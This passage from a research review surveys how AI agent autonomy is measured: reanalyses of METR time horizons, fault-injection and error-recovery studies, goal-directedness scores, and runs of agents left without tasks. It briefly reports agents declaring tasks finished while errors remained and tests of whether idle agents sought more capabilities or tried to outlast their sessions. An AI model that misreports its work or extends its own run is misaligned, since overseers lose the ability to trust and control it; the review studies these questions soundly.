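METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human task time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. On METR's graph, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes therefore looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption and found that the first rise is much easier to achieve than the second.

They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI from the results of all the models that attempted it, much as an exam board judges a question's difficulty by which students got it right. They replaced log₂ *t* in METR's formula with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), which can take almost any shape as long as difficulty never falls when human time rises. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Elsewhere it was close to the straight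 line METR assumes.

To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models did better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a version of METR's formula in which all agents share the same slope. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest agents, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding changes estimates of the past trend more than the latest estimates. It also means that the curve could have another flat or steep stretch at longer task lengths, which a straight line would hide.

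Nguyen and Fithian relate this to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. They ask five questions about any measure of this type:

- Do the tasks represent real work?
- Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each agent's ability enough, or would more numbers fit much better?
- Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and has anyone measured it well?
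- Does human time predict whether agents succeed?
- Do equal increases in the horizon stand for equal gains in ability?

They investigated only the last two and assumed favourable answers to the others. The question of whether to use one number or several matters most for deciding whether autonomy has separate parts, because a model that gives each agent a single ability cannot show that agents have two.

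On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes a human predicts well overall whether an agent will succeed, but not among tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Human time predicts success much less well in some other fields. METR found only a low correlation between the two on tasks that require understanding video. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of paid work.

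Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising result is that the ability scores their model calculates before converting them into minutes match METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The scores match METR's horizons more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's figure may therefore work better as a score for general skill at its tasks than as a literal number of minutes.

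### How much the exact number depends on the analysis

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how far the horizons depend on modelling choices. METR had just fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Barry looked for other weaknesses, mostly using Opus 4.6, the model then closest to the limit of the suite.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
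|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the tasks METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because an agent that never failed a short task would be better than the real Opus 4.6 but would get a lower 50% horizon. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there have a large effect on the fit, making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve stays above 50% for longer, and the suite has no tasks beyond 30 hours that could pull it down. But removing the failures on short tasks nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

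The adjustment for errors in human task times is the least certain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, just as the highest exam scores are more likely to include some luck. Barry could not remove the errors, so he added more, observed how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero error. Adding about as much error as was already there sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

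The drop on private tasks comes from a few problems. METR has published 34 tasks, including five in which the agent must optimise a piece of machine learning research. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on several of these, and on one the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the published tasks, and Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation. If so, the 12-hour figure partly reflects how many optimisation problems METR happened to include.

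Barry concluded that most reasonable changes lower recent 50% horizons but keep them within the published confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are so wide. The choice of tasks caused more uncertainty than the choice of formula, often a factor of two in either direction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, focused on the human times. METR treats these as exact and ignores failed attempts. If two of four people finished a task in three hours and the other two gave up after six, METR would record three hours, although the task would take a typical person longer. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's adjustment lowered them. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times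 as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every agent's horizon but does not change the rate of growth. The rate would change only if the proportional error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler identified one way this could happen but could not test it without more data from METR. If METR tended to give the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would understate how fast the horizon has grown.

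The doubling time is less robust to a change of tasks. METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments, though METR also compared slightly different sets of models.

### Does the exponential trend follow from the fit?

The formula's use of the logarithm of human time does not by itself produce exponential growth. The fit never uses release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, and METR's standard method fits each model separately. If new models had stopped improving, their horizons would have stayed level whatever formula METR used.

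METR found that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. It has not adopted an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also says that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different predictions of where growth will stop. This is a good reason not to publish such a prediction, but it also means that the past trend can't rule out a slowdown.

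The logarithm does matter for what the trend means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small step in score may be a huge or a trivial step in real ability. In Stevens's terms, the scores are ordinal. Human time does have equal intervals, so ten hours is twice five hours, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that these need not be equal intervals of difficulty for AI. It is therefore sound to say that the horizon doubled on METR's tasks, but it doesn't follow that the agents became twice as capable.

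### Team time and task complexity

As tasks get longer, human time may stop being a good unit for measuring them. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A day-long task, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide. A month of work is usually easy to divide, and people often do it better with a written plan and separate assignments. A year-long project may therefore be a collection of tasks that each last a few weeks.

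If every long project could be divided into shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the parts. Cotra doubts that this would work so neatly, because people on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that no written plan fully captures. Dividing a six-month project so that workers could do their parts without that understanding might take two months. Still, agents can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, because their labor is cheap and they will do tedious work.

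Cotra's colleague Tom proposed instead measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to complete it. A project that takes one person a year but twelve people could finish in five weeks would count as a five-week task. A hard mathematical problem that takes one person a year of thought would still count as nearly a year, because adding people would hardly help.

Evaluators could also grade AI agents' tasks by complexity, as the ALFUS group did for the missions of robotic vehicles, partly by counting subtasks and assessing the amount of replanning. Transcribing a long interview and finding a subtle error in a proof might each take a person six hours, but a complexity score would distinguish them because transcription repeats one easy operation while the proof requires many connected judgements. Complexity would be harder to measure consistently than time, because two evaluators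 could easily divide the same job into five subtasks or fifty unless they had rules for what counts as one.

A third option is to combine results from many benchmarks into one score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, using statistics similar to Nguyen and Fithian's. The index can draw on much more evidence than METR's suite because nobody has to time people on every task. However, its scores are not in familiar units, so they have no everyday meaning.

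### One component or a mixture

The time horizon gives almost no information about goal initiation or resource acquisition, because every task comes with a goal and METR supplies the computer and the tools. An agent could have a horizon of a week and never start anything by itself or obtain anything it was not given. The horizon also measures only capability, so it would stay the same if an operator required approval for every action.

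Within the dimension of capability, the time horizon combines several abilities. A task may take a person a long time because it has many steps, because one step is very difficult or because mistakes are hard to find. To succeed, an agent needs enough knowledge for each step, a workable plan, a way to track what it has done and the ability to fix its errors. In Sternberg's terms, the horizon is therefore a composite measure.

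A single score can fit the results well even if these abilities are distinct, because they may all have improved together as developers released better models. Opus 4.6's especially strong results on the optimisation problems suggest that at least one ability can improve faster than the others and raise the time horizon.

Two agents with the same horizon could reach it in different ways. In the earlier calculation about slips, an agent that slips on 5% of steps but repairs four slips in five has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. So does an agent that slips on 1% of steps and never repairs anything. Neither METR's curve nor a model that assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute of work would distinguish them. If the slip rate doubled for both agents and their repair rates stayed the same, their horizons would still be equal. But if the new slips were easy to repair, only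 the agent that repairs its errors would keep most of its horizon.

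## Tests of recovery from errors

Researchers have studied how well agents recover from errors by putting them in situations where something has already gone wrong. They have learned much more this way than by trying to infer recovery from the shape of the curve that relates success to task length.

### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a formula modelled on radioactive decay that is simpler than METR's logistic curve. Under this formula, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, *h*, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task therefore has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

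The half-life *h* determines the whole curve. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322*h*, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People succeeded on about half of METR's tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than agents at repairing failed steps, but Ord pointed out that the human results also pool people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

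The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits GPT-5 poorly. From GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate is 25 minutes. At eight hours, the model predicts 9% success, while METR's curve gives 26%. GPT-5 therefore does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the model predicts.

### What the mismatch could mean

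One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. The half-life model is the case where κ equals 1, and a value below 1 means that the risk falls. κ was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.67 would reproduce GPT-5's ratio. Hamilton suggested that people may correct their errors better, but warned that the data were limited and that the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's. The analysis persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

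The other explanation is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 35 minutes on half of all tasks and 24 hours on the rest. Its average success is then about 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 137 minutes, the same as GPT-5's, although its risk of failure stays constant within each task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity is general. If the 80% horizon on a logistic curve like METR's is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks on which the risk of failure rises as the agent works. Hamilton's low values of κ therefore don't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. It is also unclear whether GPT-5's ratio of 80% to 50% horizon is below one quarter, because Zhao's own fit to METR's public data puts it at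 about 0.29.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao found no clear evidence from such runs that any model had a falling risk of failure. For five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, no leading model showed this pattern once Zhao counted only tasks that METR had timed with people. A rising risk could mean either that errors compound or that longer tasks are harder per minute. Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths and planting errors in it.

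### Two abilities behind one horizon

Planting errors in an agent's work can show how often the agent repairs them, which affects how long a task it can complete. To extend the earlier calculation about slips, suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability *e* and repairs it with probability *r*. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 0.69 / (*e*(1 − *r*)) steps. Halving either the error rate or the share of errors left unrepaired therefore doubles this horizon.

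The next table applies the formula to two imaginary agents.

| | Frequent errors, good repair | Rare errors, no repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step, *e* | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of repair, *r* | 0.9 | 0 |
| Steps at 50% success | 346 | 346 |
| Steps at 50% success if repair is impossible | 34 | 346 |
| Success on a 100-step task | 82% | 82% |
| Success on the same task with one planted error | 74% | 0% |

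One planted error is enough to tell these agents apart. The success rate with the planted error, divided by the rate without it, equals *r* for any value of *e*. For the first agent, *r* is 74 ÷ 82, or about 0.9.

The illustration assumes that all errors are equally easy to repair, that repairs take no extra steps and that one error doesn't make another more likely. All three assumptions can be false for real agents.

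### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the last assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave a language model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models almost always got the first turn right. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best of the seven in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

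Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The model was less accurate at turn 100 when more of those answers were wrong. They scored only whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, so the drop in accuracy was not just old mistakes carrying forward. Larger models handled long conversations better, but even models with over 200 billion parameters did worse after seeing their own errors.

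Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. At 80% accuracy or better, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. These counts measure how long a task a model can carry out, not whether it can recover from an earlier mistake.

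The evidence on later models is indirect. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, took 319 cases in which an agent had stored a wrong value partway through a task, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. These models got 51% of the next few values right with an uninformative note added to the record, and 66% with a truthful note about the mistake. When the researchers instead edited the record to show the correct value but left the wrong value stored, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

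Hiding the mistake made these newer models worse. In the running-total task, correcting the conversation removed the error completely because the total existed only there, but an agent that has changed a database needs to know what it changed. Pakhomov and colleagues did not vary the number of past mistakes, so the experiment does not settle whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 make more errors after seeing many of their own.

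### Faults with and without an error message

Fault injection, long used to test conventional software, means deliberately making part of a system fail. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) applied it to the tools of agents built on six models. The 1,920 trials covered 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Each faulty trial had one fault. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message, and the fourth returned a believable but wrong value.

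| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 63% |
| Tool timed out | 92% | 60% |
| Tool no longer available | 91% | 40% |
| Tool's parameter renamed | 91% | 59% |
| Wrong value returned | 59% | 60% |

Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time, so 63% is the baseline for the recovery figures. Against that baseline, only losing a tool clearly reduced recovery. The result for wrong values may overstate recovery, because Kraishan scored the state of the simulated software. An agent that misread a number could leave the software in the right state and still tell the user something false.

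Asking two of the models to check every result did not help them notice more faults. However, the six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were small or fairly old.

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar contrast among newer agents. The study put 14 agents, each with a different model but the same scaffold, into an online survival game for seven hours. The agents had to find food, make tools, build shelters and fight monsters. Most recovered when the game gave them an explicit signal. Every agent that ran out of food eventually fed itself, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. Some recoveries were very inefficient. The game rejected 468 building sites chosen by the agent using MiMo-V2.6-Pro and accepted seven.

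The agents did worse when no error message prompted them. The game's guide explained that a finished shelter also needed a lock, which required two pieces of wood and one of stone. Five agents built all 37 parts of a shelter, but only three fitted the lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra turned to other activities as soon as the progress counter reached 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents focused on the main job, while details without a counter were easy to overlook. That is plausible, but the main evaluation was a single run, so chance may have determined which agents forgot the lock. Forgetting the lock is also an error of omission, so it is weak evidence of how well those agents repair damage they have noticed.

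### Agents that start from a real mistake

Injected faults may not resemble the mistakes that agents make by themselves. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people marked the first mistakes in 2,620 real runs. Errors of reasoning and planning most often caused a run to fail, and an injected timeout doesn't test whether an agent can find them. Ordinary benchmarks don't make up for this, since Bin and colleagues found that evaluations of command-line agents concentrate on final outcomes and cover recovery unevenly.

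In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents could recover from real mistakes. They collected 129 cases in which an agent had just made a wrong change, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. The software had usually reported that the change succeeded. They had 12 models continue from these points with four different amounts of help. An agent counted as fully recovered if it corrected the error, damaged nothing else and completed the task. In customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the customer about the error.

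| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered | All models corrected the error | All models fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

For most models, knowing that there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference to how often they recovered. Recovery rates were low partly because some errors could not be fixed. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix and could not classify the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol did not attempt the 54 cases involving personal apps. In the other two environments, the best model fully recovered from 54% of the errors with a known fix when it had a repair plan. The only proprietary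 models in the main study were OpenAI's, so its results may not apply to Claude or Gemini.

The study also shows why task success is a poor measure of recovery. In the tasks involving personal apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Conversely, Llama 3.3 70B with a repair plan corrected 26% of the errors in customer-service tasks but never achieved what the customer wanted. In one of the three environments, agents with a repair plan later undid 13 of their 84 corrections.

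Two other benchmarks apply similar ideas to agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) restarts agents from their own failed attempts without warning them, and scores noticing the problem separately from completing the task. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) replays an agent's actions up to a point before the error and lets the agent try again from there. This measures how much the agent would gain if it could undo a mistake perfectly, rather than its ability to repair the damage.

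### Noticing, repairing and stopping to ask

Recovery involves at least two abilities, because an agent can notice an error without being able to repair it. With a repair plan, GPT-OSS-20B told the customer about the error in 61% of its customer-service runs but never corrected it. Agents also often fail to notice that anything is wrong. They declared the task finished in 1,074 of the 1,350 attempts that Pakhomov and colleagues used as source material. In 393 of those 1,074, a value that the software had confirmed to the agent as set was still wrong.

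Kraishan compared models from the same family, distinguishing between noticing a fault and acting on it. Models trained to reason before answering noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts (by 9.3 percentage points) but changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points). There was no clear difference in how often they recovered. Among trials with the same kind of fault, noticing the fault was associated with recovery, but the association weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models. The evidence is suggestive at best because the comparison included only three pairs of models.

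A third response is to stop and ask a person. This does not count as error recovery, but it can be the best choice, especially if the agent cannot reverse the damage or a repair needs the customer's consent. A test that rewards only unaided repair would push developers towards agents that attempt risky repairs instead of reporting the problem.

Whether an agent asks before repairing an error also depends on its instructions. When Dokme and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Sol only where the error was, it fully recovered in 11 customer-service cases, and in nine of them it told the customer only after making the repair. When they gave it a repair plan with an instruction to ask first, it recovered in 13 cases, always after asking, and typically needed more steps. Requests for clarification, which Claude Code also makes in ordinary use, therefore don't show that an agent couldn't repair the problem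 itself.

### Does reliability rise with accuracy?

An agent that recovers well from errors should give steadier results when conditions vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability more broadly, using four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same actions, take them in the same order and cost the same |
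| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changes to its environment and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, separates successes from failures and is accurate overall |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Accuracy improved considerably over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages three dimensions and excludes a fourth, safety, because an average would hide rare disasters.

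The metric closest to recovery is fault robustness. It is an agent's accuracy when tools sometimes fail divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The planted-error example used the same ratio to calculate *r*. Most models scored close to 1. The injected faults included timeouts and error responses, the kind that Kraishan found agents usually notice, so this result does not show that agents recover from silent errors.

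The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues defined consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a proportion *p* of runs, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails or always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. When a model goes from always failing a task to sometimes succeeding, its consistency falls, which may help to explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The metric is also not fully independent of accuracy, although the researchers intended it to be, because an agent with perfect accuracy always gets a perfect consistency score.

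Their results still matter for deciding how much an agent may do unattended. The researchers point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### Changing recovery without changing the error rate

Sternberg's test of separate components requires a change that affects recovery but not the rate of new errors. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a change that affected both. Agents that chose each step by its immediate merits rarely succeeded after an early mistake. Agents that looked ahead to where each option would lead recovered much more often, wherever the first mistake occurred, but they also stayed on a correct path longer before making that mistake.

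The truthful note in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment comes closer to meeting the requirement. The agent received it only after the mistake, so it could not have affected how often such mistakes happened. But the note supplied the correct value, so the improvement shows what agents can do with better information, not that they became better at finding errors.

Task length can also affect recovery. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models had more trouble locating the first error in long records of an agent's work than in shorter ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) suggests a likely reason, which is that an agent may build many later steps on a faulty table or a wrong diagnosis. Its work is then consistent but wrong, and it may patch the latest symptom without checking the original assumption. A constant *r* would not account for this, because the chance of repair would depend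 on how long ago the error happened.

Stronger models may not be better at recovering from errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the errors they still make are deeper and harder for them to correct. If so, *e* and *r* would fall together, and time horizons could keep growing while recovery got worse. Researchers could test this by starting successive models from the same saved mistakes, provided these included enough deep errors.

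## Tests of whether agents set their own goals

Tests of task length and error recovery give the agent a goal, so they cannot measure whether it sets its own. Other tests come closer to measuring this, but "setting its own goals" can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of goal setting

A company might ask an agent to prepare its tax return. The agent forms a sub-goal when it decides to collect the invoices before adding up the expenses. It persists with its goal when it keeps looking for a missing invoice instead of guessing the amount. If it also moves money between the company's accounts to reduce the bill, it goes outside its assigned scope. If nobody had asked for a tax return, but the agent saw the deadline in a calendar and started work, it would be choosing a goal.

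| Meaning | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Forming sub-goals under a given goal | Tests of planning and, indirectly, success on long tasks |
| Persisting with a given goal | What the agent achieves compared with what its skills would allow |
| Choosing a goal when none is given | What the agent does when nobody gives it a task |
| Pursuing something outside the assigned scope | Tests that offer a forbidden shortcut, and reports of incidents |

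Strictly speaking, an agent initiates a goal only if it chooses one when none is given. Even METR's judgement tasks, such as designing new tests of AI, did not test this, because they specified what the models had to produce.

### Persisting with a given goal

A measure of persistence has to separate effort from ability, since an agent may do badly because it stopped trying or because it could do no better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

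GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the average score from random actions, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the best average the model could reach by making full use of its skills. A result of 1 means the model made full use of its skills, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's skills.

The study tested models on four main tasks in a text-only world of toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the height.

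| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three skills, plus building a specified arrangement |
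| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All five skills |

To find *R*ₘₐₓ for information gathering, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

A tower of two blocks picked at random from five averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose two models both build towers averaging 16.2 cm, which is 1.2 cm above the random average. One measures single blocks so well that it should reach 17.3 cm, or 2.3 cm above random, so its goal-directedness is 1.2 ÷ 2.3, or 0.52. The other measures so badly that 16.2 cm is the best it could do, so it scores 1.

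In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

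The results also showed that goal-directedness can differ from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness on it. They built as well during this larger task as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building alone but no better than the other models at the larger task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

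The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. In another test, a tower fell partway through construction, and the models' willingness to rebuild it mostly matched this order, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills would allow.

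The main weakness of the method is that doing well on the separate skill tests also takes effort, so a model that makes little effort on everything would appear to have poor skills and full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained the model to keep its work short, in which case taking few measurements serves a different goal. The researchers measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model with a perfect score might do nothing without instructions.

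### Agents built to invent goals

Before language-model agents became common, researchers had already worked on agents that choose their own goals. A survey by Colas and colleagues, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), calls them "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Most learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. A person normally defines the reward, but an autotelic agent picks its own goal and rewards itself for reaching it.

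*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) explains that this design is appealing because the agent can build its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones. Expressing goals in language would also let the agent combine known goals into new ones.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) does not count agents that follow instructions as autotelic, or setting their own goals, however well they understand language, because someone else chooses what they pursue. By this standard, most of today's agents do not set their own goals. Humans still influence the goals of autotelic agents, because designers usually give them one or more "goal spaces", the sets of possible goals from which they choose.

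### Eighteen runs without a task

Language-model agents have no built-in procedure for choosing goals, so Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested what they do without a task. The study ran six models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) three times each, with ten cycles per run. The agents could only store notes and send messages to the operator, who replied briefly. After each cycle, the scaffold restarted the agent with its last response as input.

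Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent carried out a project. One agent using o3 devised a variation on an algorithm inspired by ant trails and wrote a program to test it. It had no means of running the program, so it traced through the code and identified four bugs.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One using Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and revised the experiment.
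- In seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, all three runs of Opus 4.1 were philosophical, and Grok 4 had one run of each kind. Three runs per model are too few to show how consistent these tendencies are.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the session. The agents had almost no means of extending their runs, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence. The lack of requests for better tools is stronger evidence, because the agents only had to send a message to ask.

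One objection is that the agents chose their own topics, but Szeider had already given them the goal of exploring. In the prompt, Szeider described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. The o3 agent with the ant project began with the objective to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which repeats the prompt's phrase. The Gemini agent asked the operator about its purpose and learned that it was there to explore without guidance. The scaffold also restarted every agent after each response, so none could stop.

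### A larger study in simulated workplaces

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents more to work on and less encouragement. They built four sets of office files, for a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. The files contained problems an employee could deal with, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the records. Nothing changed during a run unless the agent changed it, so the agent could not have been reacting to new events.

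Ten models did 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. In 1,800 of these, the prompt was open-ended, such as "Do what you want" or "You have no assigned task". The agents read the office records in 97% of the open-ended runs but rarely acted on them.

| Outcome of open-ended runs | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing before the run reached its limit | 80.3% |
| Read at least five files and stopped without writing | 2.7% |
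| Wrote only very short or generic files | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

In the other 600 runs, the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, and the agents produced something 86% of the time. The agents could therefore write a file, although summarising is easier than finding and resolving a problem. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. Gemma 3 12B was among the models that most often mentioned the problems in the files, yet it never produced a document or set itself a task.

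Counting how often agents start something would be a misleading measure of autonomy. By that count, Apertus-8B, a small open model, would rank as the most autonomous of the ten models in the study, because it produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs. But in more than half of all its runs, it wrote only generic text.

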